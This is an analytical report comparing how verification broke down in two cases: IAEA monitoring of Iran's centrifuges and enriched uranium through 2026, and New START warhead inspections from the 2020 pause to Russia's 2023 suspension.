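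In September 2023 the IAEA said it could no longer re-establish continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and their parts, heavy water or ore concentrate, even if Iran fully resumed its commitments. It would have to create a new baseline instead, and it expected major difficulties in confirming Iran's declarations for the period without monitoring equipment. It would need special arrangements with Iran to reduce the margin of error.

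### Experienced inspectors barred

Iran next barred inspectors working under its safeguards agreement, which it had said it would continue to apply in full. The agreement allows a state to withdraw its acceptance of individual inspectors. Iran had recently barred one experienced inspector this way, and on 16 September 2023 it barred several more. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. They had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at the enrichment plants.

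Grossi acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted Iran to exclude inspectors but called the exclusion disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran's foreign ministry described it as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

The agency mainly lost expertise. It still had 124 inspectors designated for Iran in May 2025, so it could continue to staff its visits. But an inspector who has worked in a plant for years is more likely than a newcomer to notice a changed pipe connection, such as the undeclared one at Fordow in January 2023. Iran could therefore weaken inspections without reducing the number of visits.

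### How many centrifuges might be missing from the count

The IAEA could count centrifuges as Iran installed them, so its counts give a minimum for how many Iran had. According to the agency's tables, Iran had 26 cascades of advanced centrifuges installed at the start of November 2022 and 83 in late May 2025. At about 170 machines each, the 57 additional cascades held about 9,700 centrifuges, so Iran installed a little over 300 a month on average. Some of these may have come from older stocks.

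The number of centrifuges Iran made in the same period is unknown. The table below covers the 36 months from June 2022 to June 2025, using assumed figures for monthly output. It uses 300 a month as the number inspectors saw installed and leaves out older stocks and breakages.

| Assumed output per month | Made in 36 months | Seen installed | Possibly elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,800 | 10,800 | 0 |
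| 330 | 11,880 | 10,800 | 1,080 |
| 400 | 14,400 | 10,800 | 3,600 |

Inspectors can check the third column by visiting the enrichment plants, but they have no independent way to tell which row is correct. A difference of 100 centrifuges a month might have been tolerable over a four-week gap, but over three years it adds up to 3,600. If Iran also withheld or destroyed the sealed footage, the gap would start in February 2021 and the difference would reach about 5,200.

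Any surplus centrifuges might have been spares for machines that break, or stock for cascades that Iran had announced but not yet built. Both uses would reduce the number available for a hidden site, but the agency had no production or failure records to estimate by how much.

Iran Watch made a similar calculation for the period from February 2021 to May 2025. It assumed that Iran had produced 10 per cent more centrifuges than it installed, which would have left more than 1,300 advanced machines unused. For scale, Iran Watch compared this number with Fordow, which Iran originally built in secret for about 3,000 centrifuges that needed about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square metres). A plant for 1,500 would need half that space, roughly the ice surface of one hockey rink.

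Iranian claims about output do little to narrow the range. Iran News Daily's *Iran Managed to Build Over 1,000 IR-6 Centrifuges in 1 Year* puts output of the IR-6, an advanced model, at more than 80 a month. Iran has also claimed a rate of 60 centrifuges a day, or 21,900 a year. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Note on Iran's Enrichment Claims* calls this probably an exaggeration. At that rate, Iran would have built about three times as many centrifuges in three years as it had installed.

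The best evidence against a very large hidden stock is that Iran was slow to equip its declared plants. *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) noted that Iran had planned to deploy 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges by late 2021, a goal set in a law passed by parliament. By late May 2022 it had deployed about 545. If Iran had had thousands of spare centrifuges, it would probably have met that goal. But this evidence comes from just before the cameras were removed, and Iran installed centrifuges much faster afterwards. Inspectors could not tell whether it was producing more centrifuges or using stored ones.

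In 2024 inspectors at Fordow watched trucks bring in advanced centrifuges. Iran had notified the agency that it would install hundreds of extra IR-6 machines there, but the inspectors did not know where the machines had come from. An official familiar with the monitoring described the episode in Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025). The deliveries showed that Iran could assemble and hold hundreds of centrifuges at places unknown to the agency, which might learn of them only when Iran brought them to a declared site. They were not evidence of a secret enrichment plant.

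By then the United States and Iran were negotiating again, and any new agreement would have needed a baseline. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group told Reuters that piecing one together might take months. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, said the result would depend partly on Iran's cooperation and that the IAEA might still lack a complete picture. The American government would have to decide whether it could accept the remaining uncertainty. Inspectors could still check a limit on installed centrifuges, but a limit on the total number would depend on a declaration they could not fully confirm.

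On 31 May 2025 the IAEA told its Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it. The agency attributed the loss to more than four years without JCPOA monitoring. In September the IAEA (2025) linked the loss more specifically to the removal of its equipment in June 2022.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) judged that military attacks between those two reports destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges, almost 22,000 machines. That total excludes any machines Iran had stored elsewhere. A thousand uncounted centrifuges would have added little to Iran's known capacity before the attacks, but could be most of what it had left afterwards. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to include Iran's centrifuge inventories in his regular reports, according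 to the IAEA (2026).

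## Iran since June 2025: no access to the bombed sites

By June 2025 Iran had ended the monitoring of its centrifuge production, but inspectors could still measure its enriched uranium. The war that began that month ended their access to the uranium, and by late November 2026 they had not seen it for more than seventeen months.

The IAEA estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day of the first attacks. Most of it was low-enriched, but 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. The 60 per cent uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten nuclear weapons at 25 kg (one "significant quantity") each if Iran enriched it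 further.

Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the 440.9 kg figure for Iran's stock describes a single day in 2025, and that nobody outside Iran has measured the stock since. News reports often give the figure as current.

### Attack first, refusal second

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. Until then, the attacks had kept inspectors out, and Iran had not refused them access.

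Iran's refusal began on 2 July, when President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that the law lets Iran's top security body, the Supreme National Security Council, withhold inspections until it considers certain security conditions met. Iran said that it remained committed to its safeguards agreement and that the council would consider the agency's requests case by case. It also argued that the agreement had no provisions for wartime.

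Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. This dispute was more serious than the one in 2021, when Iran ended measures that the JCPOA had added but left the basic agreement in force. Article 68 of the agreement covers part of the situation Iran described. It requires a special report "without delay" after any unusual incident that might have caused a loss of nuclear material. Iran has not sent one about the bombed sites.

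The attacks of June 2025 affected seven facilities that held nuclear material: the three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and four plants at Isfahan. They also hit an unfinished reactor that held none. Thirteen other declared facilities and one smaller location in Tehran were undamaged.

| Period | Where inspectors went | Why they did not go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | Nowhere | Attacks and the agency's withdrawal, then Iran's new law |
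| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities and the smaller location | Iran gave no access to the bombed sites |
| 28 February to end of May 2026 | Nowhere | A second war, during which the agency stopped its work |
| June to November 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant only | Continuing conflict; Iran tied wider access to an end of the American threat |

Between the two wars, Iran let inspectors visit research reactors and laboratories but kept them away from the places where most of the uranium had been. By 27 February 2026, they had seen every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction.

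The bombed sites are more dangerous than a working laboratory. Rauf lists unexploded ordnance and chemical and radiological hazards from dispersed uranium compounds. These hazards could justify delaying a visit to prepare carefully, but they do not explain the missing report, which officials could write in Tehran. Iran may not know how much uranium survived under the rubble, but it could have told the agency that.

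### Five attempts to restore access

In the summer of 2025 Grossi proposed that Iran submit updated design information for the damaged plants and a special report on its enriched uranium. Routine inspections would continue at the undamaged sites while the two sides discussed how inspectors would enter the damaged ones. On 9 September he and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an understanding in Cairo that set out procedures for inspections and notifications at all declared facilities. Iran agreed to report on the bombed sites and the material in them, but the understanding gave no deadline, according to Rauf.

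UN sanctions returned nineteen days later. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had used "snapback", a JCPOA mechanism for restoring the Security Council resolutions that the deal had set aside. Those resolutions require Iran to stop all enrichment and the IAEA to verify that it has stopped, which gave the agency a new task at plants it could not enter. Iran regards the restoration as null and void, and its officials declared the Cairo understanding over.

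Iran had taken no steps to carry out the understanding by 12 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report every quarter on the uranium stockpile, and Iran formally terminated the understanding the same day. This changed little in practice, because inspectors had not entered any bombed site in the ten weeks since the understanding was reached, and Iran kept admitting them to undamaged sites after ending it.

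On 29 January 2026 the IAEA again asked Iran for declarations on the damaged facilities. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for further cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats. The IAEA told its Board that he also noted Iran had not responded to his offer to discuss how inspectors might enter the sites.

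Rauf had described the deadlock the previous November. Iran reportedly wanted guarantees against further attack before it would fully cooperate again, but he thought the other JCPOA states could give credible assurances only after the IAEA had accounted for the nuclear material. The IAEA could not do that without Iran's full cooperation.

Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and technical talks were to follow in Vienna in the week of 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, less than four weeks after Iran had warned of continuing threats. The new war made Iran's security argument for suspending safeguards much harder to dismiss, though it did not strengthen Iran's legal case.

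Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June 2026. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, for a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). The Board told Iran to provide, without delay, complete information on its nuclear material and all the access needed to check it. Neither the resolution nor a diplomatic memorandum that month reopened the bombed sites to inspectors. On 24 June Grossi was still optimistic that inspections would happen, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026).

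In September the Western members of the Board turned to the UN Security Council. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the council for the first time in 20 years. The formal basis was an older finding that Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, but the resolution also cited the June demand for access (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China, which can veto council action, voted against. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said his country would cooperate "only to the extent that circumstances and safety permit". Three days after the vote, inspectors began another visit to Bushehr.

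In October, Grossi urged Iran at the Security Council to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In his report of 13 November he asked for less, encouraging Iran to consider "incremental steps" that could lead back to normal safeguards (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The same report gave Iran's position that inspections could not resume until the American military threat had ended (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026).

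The Board met the following week. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They cited Grossi's view that no technical reason currently prevented the agency from entering the sites. But two days earlier American aircraft had struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, so inspectors might not have been safe even if there was no technical obstacle.

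On 29 November Eslami added another condition, saying that the agency could not demand inspections of facilities under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had told the Board in June that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable (IAEA, 2026), but Eslami was evidently asking the agency to condemn these particular attacks.

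### What the IAEA cannot determine

In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it had stopped enriching.

The agency could verify less in June 2026 than it could in February. In February it said it could not verify the size of the stockpile at the affected facilities, and by June it said the same of the whole stockpile. In February it could still confirm that, as of late December 2025, nobody was reprocessing nuclear material at the Tehran research reactor or at a laboratory that makes medical isotopes. By June it could no longer confirm this. Neither site was damaged in June 2025, but the agency lost its routine visits there as well after the second war began.

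In December 2025 Grossi estimated that all the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and most of the rest, had stayed at the bombed sites, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, which covered the agency's February 2026 findings, said that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the 60 per cent uranium was intact. By September 2026 the agency believed that more than 200 kg of it remained at one site, according to The Straits Times. That would leave up to 240 kg elsewhere or destroyed.

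These estimates may well be right, but inspectors have not confirmed any of them. In November 2026 the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use. That statement reflects the limits of the agency's knowledge and is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

Inspectors have never visited the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to an immediate visit. The agency planned to go the next day but cancelled when the attacks began.

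More than a year later the agency did not know the plant's precise location or whether it contained nuclear material. In February 2026 Iran said only that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* judged that Iran had meant to build it inside the mountain tunnel complex at Isfahan, which the war heavily damaged. That is plausible, but the agency has not verified it.

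Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021, which helps explain why the agency knew so little. That rule requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older rule, to which Iran reverted, normally requires the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrives, so Iran could finish most of the construction before telling the agency.

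Bomb damage may not fully explain the missing information about the plant. On 18 February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design information at AEOI headquarters in Tehran, where nobody would have to enter a damaged tunnel. By November Iran had still not provided it.

### What satellite images show

Without inspectors at the bombed sites, the IAEA relies on commercial satellite images, which show damage above ground well. On 3 March 2026 the agency saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz enrichment plant, nine days before Iran first reported attacks there. Later that month, images confirmed severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, two days after the date Iran gave for the attack.

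In February 2026, the agency reported that images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. Workers might have been clearing rubble or reinforcing the entrance, or they might have been taking uranium out.

Rauf writes that all the uranium enriched to 60 per cent could fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. Sixteen would have a combined volume of less than a fifth of a cubic metre. The cylinders must be kept some distance apart to prevent a nuclear chain reaction, but a few lorries could probably carry them all. A satellite that passes once a day could easily miss the move, and the ordinary traffic at the entrance would help to hide it.

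The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but said it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the work without access. According to INSS, Grossi said in December 2025 that satellite images showed no evidence of renewed enrichment and no activity at the Isfahan conversion plant. This is reasonable evidence that Iran had not restarted its large known plants, which would need visible repairs first. It is much weaker evidence that Iran had no small plant underground. The Institute for Science and International Security identified Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme. Satellite images can show construction at its entrances, but inspectors would have to go inside to check for centrifuges.

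### Rebuilding the inventory

Inspectors can normally re-establish how much uranium a state holds more easily than how many centrifuges it has made, but Iran's uranium containers may be buried, broken or somewhere else. As the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and that it would explain them in due time. It may have moved uranium cylinders to protect them, so finding some in an undeclared place would not by itself show that Iran meant to divert them.

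Iran would first have to declare where each batch of uranium was on 13 June 2025, what happened to it and where it is now. Specialists would then make the sites safe to enter. Rauf recommends that IAEA teams help the AEOI recover the material, catalogue it and separate it by composition and enrichment level.

If inspectors return, they could start from the agency's records of the declared material from late May and early June 2025, which include a count of the tagged storage cylinders. If they find an intact cylinder with the right tag, they can weigh it, measure the uranium's enrichment and compare the results with the records. A ruptured cylinder is far harder to account for, because the uranium may have spread through concrete, soil and equipment. Inspectors would have to sample the debris and estimate how much uranium it contains.

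The final total could fall short of 440.9 kg even if Iran had hidden nothing. If inspectors recovered 385 kg, for example, the missing 55.9 kg would contain about 34 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. Up to 8 kg of the shortfall might come from the part of the stock that the agency had only estimated, and the bombing might have scattered the remaining 48 kg or turned it into dust. But if the whole stock had filled 16 cylinders, two of them would have held about as much as was missing, so somebody could also have driven two cylinders away.

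A shortfall of about 42 kg would amount to one significant quantity. Inspectors would therefore need to account for just over 90 per cent of the stock, some of which may be in rubble, before they could say that no more than a weapon's worth was missing. Any shortfall would be more worrying because the earlier gap in the centrifuge count meant the agency could not say how many machines Iran had left to enrich the missing uranium further.

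Physical evidence could help explain a shortfall. A crushed cylinder with a matching tag and uranium in the surrounding debris would support an account of bomb damage, while an empty space in an undamaged tunnel would need a different explanation. But this evidence is less reliable if someone could have disturbed the site before inspectors arrived. At Karaj, Iran had moved the wrecked cameras before inspectors saw them. At the bombed sites, Iran has had well over a year to clear rubble and move containers without inspectors present. Rauf thinks doubts about the completeness of Iran's declarations might persist, though he notes that the IAEA has coped with difficult conditions before.

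## New START, March 2020 to January 2023: inspections stop

Iran curbed its monitoring through a law with a deadline, whereas the United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused. At the end of January 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

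### How an inspection worked

Each side could carry out eighteen inspections a year. Up to ten could be "Type One" inspections, at missile, submarine and bomber bases. The other eight, "Type Two", covered places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. Inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles only during Type One inspections. The US government explained the procedure in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate before the treaty entered into force.

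The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but did not say which site it would visit. The team leader named the site within four hours of landing. The base then had one hour to stop anyone from taking missiles away, opening silo doors or working on the warheads. The host country had 24 hours to bring the team of up to ten people to the site.

At a missile base, the escorts gave the team a written list showing how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The team leader then chose one missile to check. The inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry its warheads back through the atmosphere, and the treaty counted each as one warhead. The host could cover each re-entry vehicle to hide its design, but the inspectors could examine the covers beforehand, and the covers could not obscure the number of objects beneath them. If the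 host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the team could check it with a radiation detector.

The inspectors also read the unique identifiers on the chosen missile and on the undeployed missiles at the site. A missile that Russia had built secretly would have had no matching entry in the database, and one it had moved without notification would have been listed at another location.

The treaty let the host country reject an inspector only if that person had been charged with or convicted of a crime, had been expelled before, or had broken the inspection rules. Iran needed no such grounds when it barred the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in 2023.

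### Why a few checks supported the whole database

Each year, American inspectors could count the warheads on at most ten of Russia's nearly 500 missiles. The checks were still useful because Russia had to declare the number of warheads on every missile at the base before it knew which one the Americans would choose. Any false number could be discovered, so Russia's only safe course was to make the whole list accurate.

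The table below illustrates the odds, assuming 490 deployed missiles, eight warhead counts a year (with the other two Type One inspections going to bomber bases) and a random choice of missile each time.

| Missiles carrying undeclared warheads | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance of discovery in five years |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 (1 per cent) | 8% | 33% |
| About 25 (5 per cent) | 34% | 87% |
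| About 50 (10 per cent) | 57% | 99% |

Real inspections were not fully random, since inspectors could not reach a submarine at sea. But the Americans could also use satellite images and notifications to decide where to look. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put the number of Russian sites open to inspection at 35, so a full year's quota could cover about half of them. Russia might have hidden a handful of extra warheads, but a scheme large enough to matter would probably have been discovered within a few years.

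Both sides seem to have used every inspection they were allowed. By April 2020 they had carried out 328, including four that year before the halt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020). The other 324 match nine full years at the limit of 36 a year. The count was still 328 in February 2023, while the number of notifications had risen from 19,852 to 25,449, so the two governments had exchanged about 5,600 notifications with no inspections to check them.

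### From pause to refusal

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two governments extended it for five years, the longest extension the treaty permitted. Inspections had by then been on hold for more than ten months. The extension kept the right to inspect in force, but the two sides still had to agree on how inspectors could travel and work safely. They discussed this from mid-2021 without reaching agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (Associated Press, 2023) reports that the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for settling practical problems, met in October 2021 and then not again before inspections broke down.

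The rest of the treaty kept working, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in late February 2022. The two sides exchanged data on their forces on 1 March (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*). In April, Russia gave advance notice of a test of its new heavy missile, the Sarmat (Wan, *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control involving China, Russia and the United States*). Early that year, the State Department certified to Congress that Russia was complying with the treaty, although no American inspector had visited a Russian base for nearly two years (certification quoted in Schneider, 2022, *Trust Without Verification*).

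In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause. On 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection, and Russia responded by temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. Russia dated this decision to 8 August, but *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* dates it to 9 August. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the American notice had triggered the exemption, according to DW's *New START* (2022).

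Russia argued that inspections could not resume on equal terms. The *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) complained that sanctions had ended normal flights between the two countries and that American allies had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft carrying inspectors. Countries along the possible routes had also tightened their visa rules for Russian inspectors and crews. American inspectors faced none of these obstacles. The ministry also cited the pandemic, noting that the United States was recording more than 120,000 new cases a day. It said Russia remained fully committed to the treaty and would cancel the exemptions as soon as the two sides had solved these problems.

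The State Department called Russia's account false. It said that Russian inspectors could travel on commercial flights or authorised inspection aircraft, and that American sanctions did not prevent this (Korda, 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*). The Biden administration added that the inspectors had the necessary visas and that their aircraft had viable routes (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*).

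The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either government suggested. The treaty let inspectors use scheduled commercial flights, so the loss of direct flights did not make inspections impossible. But the treaty bound only the United States and Russia, so Washington could issue American visas and approve flight plans into American airspace but could not guarantee transit visas or overflight rights in other countries. Russia had a fair complaint about unequal travel conditions, which would have justified urgent talks about routes. It is much harder to see why it justified closing every Russian site to American inspectors, who could still get there.

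### The exemption clause

Russia relied on a specific paragraph of the treaty's protocol, not a general right to suspend inspections. The paragraph allows the inspected party to exempt facilities temporarily "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty", as quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, an article on a Russian defence website. Russia argued that its decision qualified because it was meant to restore equality between the parties, one of the treaty's principles.

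The United States called the exemption invalid. It held that the clause applied to specific conditions at specific facilities, and Russia had named none. It also argued that Russia was breaching its basic duty to facilitate inspections.

The history of the clause favours the American reading. In its analysis for the Senate, the US government said both sides had wanted the clause for facilities involved in operations "unrelated to the U.S.-Russian strategic relationship". Its examples were an air base supporting a military operation and a site badly damaged by a natural disaster. It added that the parties had agreed such exemptions should be infrequent. This was only one side's account, but the US government gave it more than a decade before the dispute, when it had no reason to tailor the account to Russia's conduct.

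Russia might have had a reasonable case for exempting individual bomber bases that it was using in the war against Ukraine, but it exempted every site at once, including missile bases and storage depots, for reasons that concerned its relations with the United States. If the treaty allowed this, either party could stop all inspections whenever it had a serious grievance. The weakness of the American position was that the analysis mentioned no limit on how many facilities a party could exempt or for how long. The word "temporarily" set no date after which the United States could say that the exemption had plainly expired.

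### The cancelled commission meeting

The commission, the obvious place to settle these questions, was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022. The day before, Russia told the United States that it was unilaterally postponing the session, according to the Arms Control Association. Ryabkov said the decision had come from the political level and the meeting was only postponed, but he later said it had "just been canceled". Russian officials cited the war in Ukraine and complaints about American compliance.

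The treaty required the commission to meet within 45 days of the proposed date, or by about 13 January 2023. Russia refused to set a new date. The American legal argument was simpler here than over inspections, because the deadline was fixed and the State Department found nothing in the treaty that excused Russia for missing it.

The cancellation also undercut Russia's explanation for the August ban. Russia had said that inspections would resume once the parties solved the problems with flights and visas, but it delayed any solution by refusing to hold a commission meeting with inspections on the agenda.

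### The finding of noncompliance

In January 2023, McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and fellow Republicans asked the administration whether Russia had exceeded any New START limit at any point since 2020. They requested an answer by 31 January (McCaul 2023).

That day the State Department sent Congress its annual report, which found Russia in noncompliance for not allowing inspections and not convening the commission in time. Korda explains that "noncompliance" was a serious but informal assessment, short of a formal finding of a violation, and that there was often a clear way to return to compliance. A senior American official said Russia could easily remedy both failures by letting inspectors in and attending a meeting.

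Russia rejected the finding on 8 February. Its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) defended the exemptions again and accused the United States of improperly removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the treaty's count. The United States said that it had exhibited the converted weapons and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. Type One inspections let each side check that the other had not restored converted weapons to nuclear use, so by keeping inspections stopped, Russia also gave up a chance to investigate its own complaint.

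In the same statement, Russia changed its conditions for resuming cooperation. In August it had asked for solutions to travel problems. Now it ruled out any concession, including a commission meeting, until Washington abandoned what Russia called its hostile policy, including its support for Ukraine. American officials could have negotiated over flight routes within the treaty, but they could not meet this demand through treaty negotiations.

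### What the United States could no longer check

The State Department treated the warhead limit separately from its two findings. It wrote that the United States was "unable to make a determination that Russia remained in compliance throughout 2022" with that limit. It reported less confidence in Russia's declarations, but added that this was "not a determination of noncompliance". It also assessed that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022.

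Russia's declared total probably explains some of this caution. In September 2022 Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. Two undeclared warheads on a single missile would have put Russia over the limit. The United States could therefore be fairly sure that Russia was close to its declared figure but still be unable to say that it had stayed within the limit all year.

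Satellites could not fully replace inspections. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each side could probably still monitor the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but that confidence in the warhead numbers would decline over time without inspections and notifications.

New START was especially exposed to this problem because it counted the warheads actually on each missile. The 1991 START treaty assumed a standard load for each missile, so a party could calculate the total from the number of missiles, which satellites help to count. This method was crude. The last START data exchange, in July 2009, showed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads when the Pentagon put the figure below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

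Russia's forces also changed while inspections were stopped. Between March 2020 and September 2022, its declared warheads rose from 1,326 to 1,549, and its deployed missiles and bombers from 485 to 540. American inspectors had not checked any of the missiles that Russia had loaded or reloaded since the halt. The increase is not suspicious in itself, because Russia reported it and the totals rise and fall as weapons go into maintenance and come back.

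The original pause probably weakened the deterrent to cheating less than the ban did. While both sides expected inspections to resume, a Russian commander who put extra warheads on a missile in 2021 had to consider that an American team might choose that missile for inspection the next year. After August 2022, that was much less likely.

Korda's estimates give a rough upper bound for what Russia might have hidden. He calculated that without treaty limits, Russia could increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from about 834 to 1,197, and on its submarine missiles from about 640 to 832. That would add roughly 555 warheads without adding any missiles that satellites could detect. He was describing what might happen after the treaty expired and had no evidence that Russia was doing it.

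Even an increase on that scale might not have given Russia a decisive advantage. A 2012 assessment by the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, quoted by Korda, concluded that Russian deployments significantly above the limits would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate, mainly because American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack. The assessment was ten years old by then and did not cover China's later nuclear expansion, but it helps explain why the State Department could report serious doubts about verification and still find no threat to national security. The United States had much more time to respond than the IAEA has with highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into weapon components within weeks.

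Because deployed warheads are a stock, a new declaration and a year or two of inspections could also have restored confidence in the current numbers. But inspectors could not have answered McCaul's question about the years since 2020. If Russia had loaded 100 extra warheads in 2021 and removed them before the inspectors returned, the missiles would have matched Russia's declarations.

### A pause without terms for ending it

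Russia's refusal accounts for only part of the gap in inspections. By the end of January 2023, the halt had lasted about 34 months, and each side had missed about 50 inspections. For about the first 28 months, the two governments had agreed to the halt, and neither was breaking the treaty by not inspecting.

The treaty's rule for emergencies was too narrow for a pandemic. If events beyond the parties' control prevented an inspection, the inspecting side could cancel it without it counting against its yearly quota. This worked for a snowstorm or a grounded aircraft, but the rule included no procedure for restarting the whole inspection system after two years.

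When the United States declined to renew the pause in June 2022, it restored only the legal right to inspect. The two sides had still not agreed on health rules, travel routes or who would go first. Russia could therefore complain that the Americans were trying to return "without prior arrangement" and cite unfinished pandemic protocols, and it did not yet have to say that it didn't want inspectors at all.

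The parties could have settled these points when they agreed to the pause, or when they extended the treaty in 2021. For example, they could have set health conditions that would end the pause automatically and scheduled the first inspection in each country for the same week. Inspections might then have resumed before the invasion of Ukraine, while normal flights were still running. By the summer of 2022, the parties had to deal with sanctions and closed airspace as well as the virus.

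Even with better terms, Moscow would probably have stopped inspections at some point during the war, given what it said in February 2023. But the United States would have had warhead counts from 2021 or early 2022 instead of March 2020, and Russia would have had to halt inspections that were already running.

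## New START, February 2023 to February 2026: suspension and expiry

On 21 February 2023, less than two weeks after Russia rejected the American finding of noncompliance, President Vladimir Putin told parliament that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He stressed that Russia was not withdrawing. The Biden administration had thought he might announce a withdrawal, according to Bugos.

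Putin's conditions for returning to the treaty went well beyond flight routes and visas. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reported that he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring France and the United Kingdom, which were not parties to the treaty, into arms control talks.

On 28 February, Putin signed a law formalising the suspension. The law gave the president alone the power to decide whether Russia would return to the treaty, according to Bugos's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* (2023). In Iran, by contrast, parliament had ordered the government to curb inspections and had threatened officials who refused.

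### What Russia stopped and what it kept

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the announcement an official confirmation of existing Russian policy. This was true of inspections, which Russia had refused since August 2022, and of the treaty's commission, which it had refused to convene since November. But Russia also ended its notifications about missiles and launchers, which it had still been sending until February 2023, and its part in the data exchanges, which it had joined as recently as September 2022. The Arms Control Association quoted Ryabkov as saying on 29 March that "all forms of notifications, all data exchange, all inspection activities" were suspended.

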